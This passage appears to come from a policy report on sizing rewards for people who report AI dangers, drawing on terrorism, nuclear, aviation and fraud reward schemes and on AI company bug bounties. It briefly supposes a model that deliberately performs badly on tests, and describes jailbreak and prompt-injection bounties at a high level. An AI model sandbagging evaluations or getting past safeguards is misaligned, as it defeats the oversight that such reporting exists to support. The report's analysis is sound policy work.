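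Two engineers might also report the same fault independently on the same day. Taken literally, the formula pays neither of them, because the developer would still have fixed the fault if only one of them had reported it. Paying both in full would cost twice as much for the same benefit. The sensible solution is to split one reward between them, but the formula does not determine each engineer's share.

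These rewards would also need a source of funding, because preventing a disaster doesn't bring in money as a penalty does. A legislature could use taxes or charge frontier developers a fee, and either could easily fund a few $5 million rewards a year. But if the reward were 10% of the expected loss averted, a report that cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point would earn $1 billion, about three times what the SEC's reward fund held in September 2025. Any real programme would therefore need a cap. It would also need some protection against people who create a danger in order to report it, since there would be no penalty larger than the reward to deter them.

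### Whether the formula rewards alarming descriptions

A relator can't increase the penalty for Medicare fraud by describing the fraud more dramatically, because a court works out what the government lost. Under a harm-averted rule, the agency often has to estimate the harm from an account given by the person who wants the reward. If she persuades the agency that the model could do $100 billion of damage rather than $10 billion, her reward rises tenfold. She could do this honestly, by describing the worst outcome she thinks possible.

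The problem is much worse when the harm is human extinction. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100,000 trillion. A report that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion would avert about $100 million of harm and earn $10 million at a 10% share. No expert can tell a one-in-a-billion reduction from no reduction, so almost any report that mentioned extinction could support a claim for millions. Employees might then spend their time on speculative catastrophes and neglect more ordinary problems, such as a monitoring tool that someone forgot to switch back on.

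The agency could make its own estimate and ignore the reporter's figures. This would help, although she would still choose which test results to send.

There is still a good reason to pay more for reports of greater dangers. Beri and Baker suggest that the high stakes of AI may give wrongdoers an extra incentive to retaliate. If so, people who report the worst dangers have the most to lose and need larger rewards. This supports raising the reward somewhat with the danger, but not in exact proportion to it.

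### Rewards for preventing terrorism

The US State Department has for decades paid for information that averts harm, without calculating how much harm was averted. Its Rewards for Justice programme pays for information about terrorism. *Rewards for Terrorism Information Publicized* (Dittmer, 1991) recounts that the programme began in 1984 by paying only for information that led to an arrest or conviction. In December 1988 the department extended it to information that prevents an attack, and raised the maximum reward to $500,000. Congress raised the maximum to $2 million after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103.

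The U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program* now caps rewards at $25 million, but the Secretary of State can exceed the cap by personally deciding that a larger reward is necessary to fight terrorism. The Secretary has "sole discretion" over the amount, which no court can review. Congress provides the money, so a reward does not depend on the government collecting a fine or recovering funds.

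The State Department inspector general's *Audit of the Process To Approve, Disburse, and Report Rewards for Justice* (2017) describes how officials decide the size of a reward. A government agency that received the information usually nominates the person who provided it. A 13-member committee, which includes the CIA and the FBI, then votes on whether to pay and then on how much. The Secretary of State must approve any reward of $100,000 or more.

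For a prevented attack, the committee must consider how credible and specific the information was, how serious the danger was, how much the information helped to avert it, and what risk the informant and their family took. These factors roughly cover the harm averted and the burden of reporting, but the committee does not have to put a probability on the attack or a dollar value on the damage. A related programme for fugitives accused of war crimes considers the burden of reporting even more directly. According to VOA, one factor is how much money the informant and their family would need to stay safe.

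The department paid 19 rewards in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, worth almost $22.7 million, an average of about $1.2 million each. Running the programme cost roughly another $2.7 million. The programme had paid more than $125 million to over 80 people by 2017, and Sandboxx's *State Department increases its bounty for the leader of al-Qaeda* gives a later total of more than $250 million to over 125 people. So a government can spend forty years paying large rewards for prevention without a formula for setting them.

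It is much less clear whether the programme pays the right amounts. The State Department's official web page, *Rewards for Justice Program*, describes the programme as effective, but its total for rewards paid combines those for preventing attacks with those for putting terrorists in prison. The inspector general found that officials had followed the approval rules in all 19 cases, but this does not show that the rewards matched the dangers. The department also failed to send Congress the legally required reports on 13 of the 19 payments, and sent the other six late.

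An AI programme would probably need to be more open, because an engineer deciding whether to risk her career has to predict what she would receive, and a secret vote by 13 officials is hard to predict. AI dangers can also be harder to confirm. A terrorist plot involves people who intend harm, and often weapons or messages that show their intent, whereas a model that could help with an attack may be dangerous before anyone has thought of using it for one.

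### Rewards for reports of illicit nuclear weapons material

An older American law deals with a danger closer in scale to the worst that people fear from AI. Since 1955 the government has offered up to $500,000 for original information about atomic weapons, or the plutonium and enriched uranium used to make them, that were illegally imported or made in the country. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Information Rewards* also covers attempts, conspiracies and illegal exports, so the government can pay even if it recovers no material.

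The Attorney General decides the amount, and the President must approve any reward of $50,000 or more. The *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Regulations* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1982) require a committee of three senior Justice Department officials to consult the government's nuclear agencies and recommend a figure, normally within 60 days. The amount depends on how much material the government recovered or could recover, how dangerous it was, and how useful, good and hard to get the information was. The money comes from intelligence funds, and the courts cannot review the decision. A foreign informant and their immediate family may also receive permanent residence, a benefit that could matter more than the money to some AI workers on temporary visas.

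It is unclear whether anyone has ever collected this reward. Neither the statute nor the rules require the government to publish payments.

The cap has not kept up with the danger, or even with inflation. In 1955, $500,000 was worth about $6 million in today's money. A tip that stopped terrorists from getting plutonium for an attack on Americans might also qualify for Rewards for Justice, whose definition of terrorism includes helping a group to acquire nuclear material. The same information could then earn up to $500,000 under one law and $25 million under the other. Neither cap bears much relation to the harm averted. If a nuclear explosion in a city would do $1 trillion of damage, a tip that reduced its probability by one percentage point would avert $10 billion of expected damage, which is 400 times the larger cap.

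### Near misses in aviation

Aviation gets many early warnings without paying for them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

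The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a confidential reporting system. It asked NASA to run the system so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that punishes them. NASA removes the names from each report and warns the organisations that can fix the hazard.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) offers pilots limited immunity as an incentive to report. The FAA promises not to fine them or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. It can still record that a violation occurred. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

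NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports since 1976 and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It still describes the accidents prevented as "unknowable", so it is hard to see how anyone could have paid pilots according to the harm they averted. A flat $1,000 per report would now cost over $120 million a year, mostly for reports that lead to no alert.

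The same bargain could work for honest mistakes at AI companies. An engineer who forgot to switch a monitoring tool back on might report it if her employer and the regulator both promised not to punish her. The bargain would do much less for someone who reports a decision by her bosses. She fears her employer and the rest of the industry, whereas a pilot fears the regulator, which can promise not to act. Removing her name from the report may not help either if, for example, only two people saw the test result it describes.

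### Severity bands

A severity band is a range of dangers that all earn the same reward or share the same maximum. Police rewards already use bands like this, and nobody tries to calculate the harm from each crime. The State of California's *Governor's Reward Program* (2019) allows up to $50,000 for information that solves certain crimes, and up to $100,000 for information that solves certain crimes against first responders or the burning down of a place of worship. In Austin, Texas, tipsters who call the Crime Stoppers programme receive amounts that roughly follow a payment matrix, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crime Stoppers*.

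An AI programme could have three bands. The amounts here are only illustrations:

| What investigators confirm | Reward |
|---|---|
| The developer skipped a required test or safeguard, but the model shows no sign of being able to do serious harm | $100,000 |
| The model can do serious harm, such as breaking into other companies' systems, and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this | $1 million |
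| The model can give expert help with an attack that could kill more than 50 people, and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this | $5 million |

The main advantage is that investigators no longer have to agree on the probability of a disaster. Experts who put it at 1% and 0.01% might well agree, after a week of testing, that the model gives expert help with a bioweapon. An engineer who reported the danger could not raise her reward above $5 million by arguing that it might lead to extinction. The agency could also pay once it had confirmed the danger, so she would still get her reward even if the developer ignored her.

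Fixed amounts might also make payment more predictable. The criminologist Arthur Lurigio, who helped evaluate Crime Stoppers in its early years, told MPR News (*Do cash rewards for crime tips work?*, 2019) that "it was getting an award that mattered", more than the exact amount. Crime tips are a weak guide to AI insiders, who may be giving up millions, but predictable payment should matter to them too. If clear rules raised the chance of payment from 25% to 80%, the reward needed to cover a $2 million loss would fall from $8 million to $2.5 million.

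Bands create disputes over cases near their edges. Moving a report from the middle band to the top one adds $4 million to the reward, so a reporter whose case is close to the line has a strong reason to exaggerate. Adding more bands would make each jump smaller, but investigators would have to make finer distinctions. Bands based only on what a model can do would also put a model used by five vetted laboratories in the same band as an equally capable one released to a billion people. The rules could fix this by reserving the top band for models that the public can use or will soon be able to use.

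Bands are cruder than a real estimate of the harm averted, but they are probably good enough for setting the amount, because what insiders would lose by reporting does not grow a hundredfold when the danger does. A legislature would still need a rough idea of the harm to decide where each band begins.

Bands work worst for dangers that investigators cannot confirm. An engineer might suspect, from a few odd results, that a model deliberately performs badly on tests. If nobody can yet show whether she is right, her report fits none of the three bands, even though it might be a very good reason to delay the release and run more tests.

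## Can a reward be set by the value of the information?

Even a warning that nobody can confirm yet may be worth paying for if it improves a decision. Economists value information by how much it improves the average outcome of a decision. A reward could be a share of that value.

### Deciding whether to delay a release

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model hides a capability that would cause a $2 billion loss. Delaying the release would prevent the loss but cost $150 million, mostly in lost sales and lost benefits to users. The expected loss from allowing the release is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the cost of a delay. Without further information, the regulator therefore allows the release.

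Now suppose an insider can show conclusively whether the capability exists. The regulator then delays only when it needs to, which happens 5% of the time, so its expected loss falls to 5% of $150 million, or $7.5 million.

*information value* = $100 million − $7.5 million = $92.5 million

A 10% reward share would come to $9.25 million, slightly more than the $8 million an insider needs to make up for a $2 million loss if the chance of payment is 25%.

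The $92.5 million is an average of two outcomes. If the evidence shows that the model is dangerous, the regulator avoids a $2 billion loss by paying for a $150 million delay, so it gains $1.85 billion. If the evidence shows that the model is safe, the regulator does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. The reward therefore depends on when the payer calculates the value. If it does so before anyone sees the evidence, it owes $9.25 million even to an insider who shows that the model is safe. If it waits, the reward for confirming a danger is $185 million, more than half of the SEC's reward fund. Paying only for confirmed dangers, at a much smaller share of the value, would be more practical. A 0.5% share would again give a reward of $9.25 million.

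Unlike harm averted, information value subtracts the cost of acting on the warning. If preventing the $2 billion loss required a delay that cost $1.9 billion, the warning would be worth only $100 million.

### Reports that change nothing

If a second engineer sends in the same test result after the regulator has delayed the release, her report has no information value, although she took the same risk as the first.

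Independent evidence, by contrast, can matter even when it points the same way as earlier evidence. In this example, the regulator should delay if it puts the chance of danger above 7.5%, where the expected loss equals the cost of a delay. Suppose an engineer reports odd results that 50% of dangerous models and 35% of safe ones would produce. The regulator's estimate rises from 5% to 7%, so it still allows the release and the report is worth nothing by itself. If another engineer then reports an independent warning sign of the same strength, the estimate rises to 9.7% and the regulator delays. It would be perverse to pay only the second engineer, since neither report would have been enough alone.

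A report that clears a model can also be valuable. If the regulator's starting estimate is 10%, it expects to lose $200 million by allowing the release, which is more than the $150 million cost of a delay, so it will delay. An engineer who shows that the alarming results came from a broken test saves it that $150 million, while one who confirms the danger saves it nothing because it would have delayed anyway. The developer has good reason to supply reassuring evidence itself, so a government would seldom need to pay for it. But a regulator might find the evidence more believable from someone with nothing to gain from the release.

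The table shows how much the value of conclusive evidence depends on what the regulator believed beforehand.

| Regulator's estimate of the chance of danger | Decision without a report | Value of conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $18.5 million |
| 5% | Release | $92.5 million |
| 10% | Delay | $135 million |
| 50% | Delay | $75 million |
| 90% | Delay | $15 million |

Evidence is worth most when the regulator is close to undecided. An engineer can't know whether that is the case, so the value of the information is a poor basis for promising insiders a reward.

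The value of the information also depends on what the recipient can do with it. No American regulator can yet block a dangerous model, so for now a warning about a lawful but dangerous release is mainly useful to others, such as the developer's customers.

### What a regulator can learn from silence

If a reward is large enough, a regulator can also learn something when nobody claims it. *Whistleblowing bounties and informational effects* (Nan, Tang and Zhang, 2024) models this for corporate fraud. In the model, a company seeking money from investors claims to be good, and an insider has some information about whether that is true. The regulator sees whether the insider reports, then decides how hard to investigate.

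Raising the reward has two opposite effects in the model. People with weaker evidence come forward, so a report becomes a less reliable sign of fraud. But silence becomes a more reliable sign that there is no fraud, because even someone with weak evidence would probably have reported it. This saves effort for the regulator, according to a summary of the research by HKUST, Tang's university in Hong Kong.

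An example with made-up figures shows how this might work for AI. Suppose that when a model is dangerous, insiders see a strong warning sign 60% of the time, a weak one 30% of the time and none 10% of the time. When a model is safe, they see a strong sign 2% of the time and a weak one 18% of the time. A small reward persuades only people who have seen a strong sign to report, while a large reward also persuades those who have seen a weak one. The regulator initially estimates a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. With the small reward, that estimate rises to 61% after a report and falls to 2.1% after silence. With the large reward, it rises to only 19% after a report but falls to 0.7% after silence.

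Which reward is better depends on how worried the regulator already was. The next table uses the same $2 billion loss and $150 million delay, and assumes that the regulator delays after any report. It leaves out the cost of the rewards.

| Starting estimate | Information value with small reward | Information value with large reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $19 million | $4 million |
| 5% | $53 million | $55 million |
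| 7% | $75 million | $89 million |

The large reward mostly causes needless delays when danger is unlikely, but it is worthwhile when danger is more likely because it catches cases that the small reward would miss. Nan and colleagues likewise conclude that a fraud regulator should encourage more whistleblowing when it already has stronger suspicions and when insiders are better informed. HKUST's summary suggests higher bounties at firms more prone to fraud, or during economic booms. For AI, this might mean larger rewards at a developer that has skipped tests before or is rushing to catch up with a competitor.

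The model fits AI only partly, because it focuses on what the regulator learns from the fact that someone reported, and an AI insider may also be able to attach test results. If the regulator can tell strong evidence from weak, it can ignore the weak reports, and the large reward in the first row of the table would be worth $19 million instead of $4 million. So reports lose less of their value when they contain evidence that the regulator's staff can check.

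However, a lack of reports is probably less reassuring in AI than in fraud. Somebody usually knows about a fraud because somebody has to commit it, but a model can have a dangerous capability that nobody at the company knows about, for instance because nobody ran the right test. Silence from forty people is much stronger evidence that a model is safe if they saw the results of a thorough test than if they never tested it.

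A regulator that takes a lack of reports as reassurance may also investigate too little. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* models a company that also has an auditor. In the model, if the government encourages whistleblowing, the enforcer investigates less when nobody reports, which gives the auditor less reason to be careful. Under some conditions, audits get worse and detection becomes less efficient overall. This could matter for the external safety auditors that American frontier developers are supposed to hire.

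### Originality, significance and assistance

Existing reward programmes don't calculate information value, but some of their rules approximate it.

Originality rules deal with duplicate reports. The SEC counts information as original only if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the agency didn't already have it from someone else. Under the False Claims Act, once one relator has sued, no other private person can bring a related suit based on the same facts. The SEC's other main criteria are how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. Significance roughly measures how much the report changed what the agency did. Assistance matters because confusing documents may not change any decision until somebody explains them. Hickey's *Incentivizing Whistleblowing in the United States* describes the payments in some American laws as given in exchange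 for cooperation with investigations and prosecutions, which is more than handing over a tip.

These criteria have a limited effect on the amount. For the same penalty, the SEC pays at most three times as much for the best information as for the least useful information that qualifies, even if the best is worth a hundred times as much. The criteria matter mostly in large cases, since whistleblowers in smaller cases normally receive the full 30%.

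A strict originality rule also makes reporting riskier. Suppose an engineer needs an $8 million reward to break even, but thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague has already reported the same thing. If only the first report earns anything, she needs $16 million. A programme could reduce this problem by paying a smaller reward for independent confirmation, which often has some value because the first reporter might be mistaken.

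### What AI companies pay outside finders

Bug bounties are the closest thing to a working market for information about faults in AI models. OpenAI's first bounties offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded faults in how its models behave. The company's reason was that these were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

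OpenAI has since changed its position on some of them. In March 2026 it announced a Safety Bug Bounty for reports of abuse and safety risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. It also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and leaks of the company's proprietary information. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may pay for other faults case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

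OpenAI's safety bug bounty pays at most $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible fault reported with suggested fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In the first few days, OpenAI paid for two reports at an average of $500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

Security flaws can earn far more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for most critical flaws in its core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, before bonuses. OpenAI multiplies the payment for high-quality reports because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix the flaw. The SEC pays extra for assistance on the same principle.

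OpenAI and Anthropic both run separate programmes on biological dangers that pay for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. In July 2026 OpenAI raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, with the amount depending on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records earlier maximums of $15,000 in the company's first programme of this kind and $25,000 in the next.

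OpenAI's earlier rules based rewards on both originality and significance. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who got past the safeguards on all ten test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. Anyone who later found the same thing could claim neither prize.

Google's programme for AI products pays most for attacks that change a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek, these earn up to $20,000 in its flagship products and up to $15,000 in its standard ones. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the total to $30,000 (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Finders must verify the fault themselves and explain the risk in plain language (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). This shifts some of the checking from Google to the finder,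 which is useful when many companies complain of receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

A bounty can be useful even if nobody wins it. In an early test of the safeguards described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. If Anthropic had thought it 50% likely that one existed, and 80% likely that a search of that size would find it, the failed search should have lowered the 50% estimate to 17%. In a later public challenge with 339 participants, one team did find a universal jailbreak and another found a borderline one. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, or about $160 per participant.

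### Whose decision the price reflects

A company sets its bounties by what the information is worth to the company, which can be very different from what it is worth to everyone else.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws at all. Nine of the ten companies whose policies mentioned model theft accepted reports of it. Only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and only one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (made-up output) did. Model theft harms the developer directly, whereas the harm from a jailbreak may fall on other people.

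Some companies gave other reasons for these exclusions, saying that a fault had no measurable effect on security or that they could not reproduce it. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. If a company can't fix a fault, learning about it doesn't change what the company fixes, so a low reward makes sense from the company's point of view. But the same report might lead a regulator to restrict the model or a hospital to decide not to buy it.

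Piao and colleagues also compared prices at 33 companies that have public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale for AI flaws as for ordinary software flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None had a higher top reward for AI flaws than for ordinary ones.

The price of a bounty also leaves out the report's value to other developers. A technique that works on one company's model often works on several, so a report that one company already has may be new to another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that they often don't share their data. The finder has to report the same fault to each developer separately, using different forms. Longpre and colleagues built a system that can send one report to several developers and public bodies at once.

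Confidentiality terms can make sharing harder. Anthropic's programme for universal jailbreaks and OpenAI's biological programme both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say publicly that they take part, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. There are good reasons not to publish a working method of getting biological weapons advice. Those reasons are weaker for a confidential report to a regulator or another developer, but Anthropic's terms make no exception for either.

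*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the programmes for being too narrow and paying too little. It found that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post says that OpenAI's systems were most likely already mostly robust, but that outsiders can't check because the company doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why. It recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports where safe.

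The post also objects to OpenAI's rule that an attack on a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. This criticism is fair, because someone who tried an attack with a 5% success rate on 100 users would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule makes reports easier to check, but it also discourages people from reporting some faults that are worth fixing.

Finders also have little bargaining power. They have to reveal the fault before the company decides how much to pay, and they can't take the information back if the offer is too low. Anthropic judges reports by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI also reserves the right to decide the amount. A government programme would need published rules, and preferably an appeals process, to avoid the same problem.

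Bounty prices are a poor guide to how large a reward an insider would need. Anthropic's $35,000 maximum is a little over three weeks' pay for its median engineer. That amount can attract outside finders because they give up only their time, and success may help their careers. An insider needs no time to find the information but could lose $2 million by reporting her employer.

### Misconduct by the company that pays

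Bug bounties pay for reports of faults in products. None of the programmes described here pays for evidence that the company skipped a required test, hid a result or misled a regulator. One reason is the conflict of interest. A simpler one is that the managers responsible already know what they did, so a report would give them little new information. The same report could be worth $92.5 million to a regulator.

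The usual rule against paying for duplicates makes this worse. Google (2023) excludes faults it already knows about. The rule is reasonable while a company is fixing a fault, but it also means the company would owe nothing for a dangerous capability it had found and concealed. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model can help with an attack, and the developer releases the model without disclosing the result. An outsider who discovers the capability six months later might be told only that her report was a duplicate. If she had signed a non-disclosure agreement, she might also feel unable to tell anyone else.

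Companies could reduce the problem by recording when they first learned of each fault and letting an independent body inspect the records. If a company then rejected a report as a duplicate, the rejection would be evidence of how long it had known about the fault.

Someone other than the developer can also pay. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for finding ways past the safeguards of leading companies' models. An independent organisation could also define in advance which capabilities count as dangerous and pay anyone who shows that a released model has one. It would have less reason than the developer to reject an embarrassing result. However, paying the public to search for dangerous capabilities could spread knowledge of how to use them, and this risk grows as models improve.

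Outsiders can test only the models they can access. They may discover that a released model is dangerous, but they can seldom prove that the developer knew. The forum post mentions a proposal to offer large sums to people who disclose major safety risks that AI companies are hiding. Those payments would go mostly to insiders and would have to come from someone other than the company.

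## Do rewards that grow with harm make people wait to report?

If a reward is a share of the damage done so far, it grows for as long as the violation continues, so an insider who wants the money has a reason to wait before reporting. In AI, this delay could leave a dangerous model in use for months after somebody knew about the danger.

*Whistle Blowing* (Depoorter and De Mot, 2004) analyses this problem for the False Claims Act. In its model, the interests of relators, the whistleblowers who sue, differ from the government's in two ways. A relator sues whenever the expected recovery exceeds the expected cost of suing, even if the suit weakens the government's bargaining position in a larger dispute. And because the reward depends on the recovery, the fraud does not end at the best time for society. Competition between whistleblowers reduces the second problem but doesn't eliminate it, because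 stigma and lost job prospects also discourage the competitors from reporting.

### When waiting pays

Suppose an insider could collect $1 million by reporting a violation today, and the reward is growing at 40% a year because the violation is growing. If she waits a month, the reward rises by about $33,000. But she gets the money a month later, which costs her about $4,000 if she discounts future money at 5% a year. She might also lose the claim, for instance because a colleague reports first. If that risk is 20% a year, a month's wait costs her another $17,000 on average. Overall, she gains about $12,500 by waiting.

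In general, waiting pays as long as

*g* > *r* + *h*

where *g* is the growth rate of the reward, *r* is her discount rate and *h* is the rate at which she risks losing the claim. Here 40% is greater than 5% plus 20%, with 15% to spare. If the government cut the reward by more than 15% for each year of delay, she would do better to report at once.

The cost of reporting makes waiting more attractive. Suppose she would lose $800,000 by reporting, so that a $1 million reward leaves her only $200,000 better off. If a colleague reports first, she loses the reward but avoids the $800,000 cost. A year's delay therefore costs her 25% of $200,000, or $50,000, and the reward has to grow by 5% a year to make up for it. The cut in the reward needed to remove her motive to wait rises from 15% a year to 35%.

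Few violations grow at a constant percentage rate. With treble damages and a 20% reward share, a fraud that costs Medicare a steady $1 million a month adds $600,000 to the reward each month, so the reward's growth rate falls from 100% a year after one year to 50% after two and 25% after four. Ignoring reporting costs, an insider who faces the same 5% and 20% rates does best by waiting four years. She has only a 45% chance of still having a claim by then, but the reward has reached $28.8 million. Adjusted for risk and interest, waiting four years is worth $10.6 million when the fraud begins, about nine times as much as reporting after two months. Medicare could lose another $46 million between month two and the end of year four.

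### How a waiting insider can lose the reward

The 20% is only an illustration. The real risk depends on who else knows and on how the law treats people who report late.

Under the False Claims Act, once one whistleblower sues, no other whistleblower can sue over the same facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2021) describes a second bar, on suits based on information that is already public, so a newspaper article can also end a claim unless the whistleblower was the original source of the information.

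A strict first-to-file rule can also be abused. The jurist William Blackstone noted in 1768 that English offenders had often got their friends to sue them first, which blocked anyone else from suing. A statute had partly stopped this.

The company may also act first. Under the Justice Department's programme for corporate crime, a company may avoid prosecution if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint and before the department contacts it. So an insider who complains to her manager and then waits gives the company four months to report itself. The company might also fix the problem, which would stop the reward from growing.

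Filing deadlines put much less pressure on insiders. According to Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Question of the Week* (2025), a relator normally has six years from the violation to sue. The deadline can instead fall three years after the government learned, or should have learned, of the fraud, but no later than ten years after the violation. In a steady fraud, these deadlines eventually stop the reward from growing, because the oldest claims expire as fast as new ones arise.

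Constantine Cannon, which represents whistleblowers, also warns that emails get lost and witnesses forget. The firm has a commercial reason to want people to call soon, but the warning is sensible because weaker evidence makes payment less likely even if nobody else reports.

### Whether people really wait for the money

There is little evidence that rewards that grow with harm make people wait to report. According to Carson, Verdu and Wokutch's *Whistle-Blowing for Profit*, critics have accused relators since at least 1990 of letting fraud grow, but the three saw no sign that this happens often. Relators' lawyers say delays happen because they have to build complicated cases against sophisticated companies while protecting their clients from retaliation. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, most of the first tips came within a year, though few of those whistleblowers were hoping for a reward.

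People who delay reporting to get a bigger reward are unlikely to admit it, so the lack of confessions is weak evidence that nobody does this. A better test would compare how long people wait under growing and fixed rewards, but nobody seems to have published one. Court records may show when a fraud began and when the whistleblower sued, but the whistleblower could have been waiting for a larger reward, afraid to report, or unaware of the fraud.

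Fear of retaliation is common and would cause delay even without a reward. In one study that Carson and colleagues cite, at least two thirds of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire. Other researchers think such figures exaggerate the problem and have found retaliation rates of 6 to 38%, but even those rates could make someone hesitate. In a survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, only half of the employees who saw illegal or wasteful activity in 1992 said they had reported it. Few of the others are likely to have been waiting for a reward to grow.

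Trying to solve the problem inside the company also takes time. Iwasaki cites surveys in which most whistleblowers reported internally first, even when a reward did not require it. A conscientious engineer might give her manager three months to rerun a test, and the records would look the same as if she had spent those months waiting for the reward to grow.

### How agencies treat delay

Agencies other than the SEC can also pay less for a late report. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, prompt reporting can raise a relator's share and substantial delay can lower it. Some of the clearest examples come from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets and has a reward programme similar to the SEC's.

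In 2019 the CFTC reduced a reward to about $2.5 million because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. Its officials explained that early reports limit harm to the public and speed up investigations, according to Orrick's *CFTC awards a reduced $2.5 million to whistleblower after reporting delay* (2019). The National Law Review describes a later case in which one whistleblower's tip led the CFTC to open its investigation and another reported that the violations were continuing. The second whistleblower received less because the CFTC decided that they should have come forward sooner.

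A good excuse for reporting late may not be enough. In one order, the CFTC (2024) found a whistleblower's delay unreasonable even though it accepted that "some extenuating circumstances" explained part of it. The public version of the order omits the percentage the CFTC paid, so future whistleblowers can learn little from it about how much a delay would reduce their award.

In May 2025 the CFTC paid about $700,000 to a whistleblower whose tip had prompted an investigation and described the misconduct that the agency later penalised. It reduced the reward because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report and had taken part in the wrongdoing, according to the announcement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Awards Approximately $700,000 To Whistleblower* (2025). It is unclear how much of the reduction was for the delay.

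The CFTC also seems to pay more to the person who reports first. In 2026 it rewarded several people in one case, and the largest share apparently went to the person whose tip had started the investigation, even though they gave only "limited assistance" afterwards, according to Constantine Cannon.

None of these cases shows that anyone waited in order to increase the reward. The CFTC only had to decide whether the delay was reasonable.

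These reductions could still discourage strategic delay if they are large enough. When the government joins a False Claims Act suit, the relator's share can fall from 25% to 15%, a cut of 40%. An insider whose reward grows by 15% a year while she waits would make up for that cut in about three and a half years. The SEC can reduce a whistleblower's share from 30% to 10%, which would take her more than seven years to make up. But once she has waited long enough to receive the full cut, further delay doesn't reduce her share any more, so the cut no longer gives her a reason to report sooner.

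Agencies also have to avoid punishing people for reporting to their employer first. The CFTC paid about $1.25 million to a whistleblower who had done this. The National Law Review's *Wait for it* describes the rule behind the award: if a whistleblower comes to the agency within 120 days of reporting internally, the agency uses the date of the internal report. That window seems reasonable for fraud, but it could be too long for a dangerous AI model, which a developer might finish testing and release well within four months.

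### How delay could work at an AI company

Some penalties proposed for AI companies would make a percentage reward grow very fast. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, would set a maximum penalty of $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. An insider who received 30% of the maximum could collect $3 million by reporting on the first day and $30 million by reporting on the tenth. Meanwhile, the developer would be running a model that the government had tried to restrict.

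New York's RAISE Act has a smaller version of the same problem, because its maximum penalty triples after the first violation. With a 30% reward share, an insider could receive up to $300,000 for reporting the first violation, or up to $1.2 million if she waited for a second and the state penalised both.

Basing the reward on harm averted largely reverses the incentive to wait. If a fraud would otherwise last five years, a report after two months prevents 58 months of losses, while a report after four years prevents only 12. The same is true of a dangerous model if the agency counts all the future harm. If it counts only the harm expected over the next year, an engineer might do better to wait until the model has ten million users instead of ten thousand. Suppose the expected harm doubles every six months, so the reward grows at a continuously compounded rate of about 139% a year. Waiting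 would be unprofitable only if she risked losing the claim at a rate above 134% a year, which means at least a 74% chance of losing it within twelve months.

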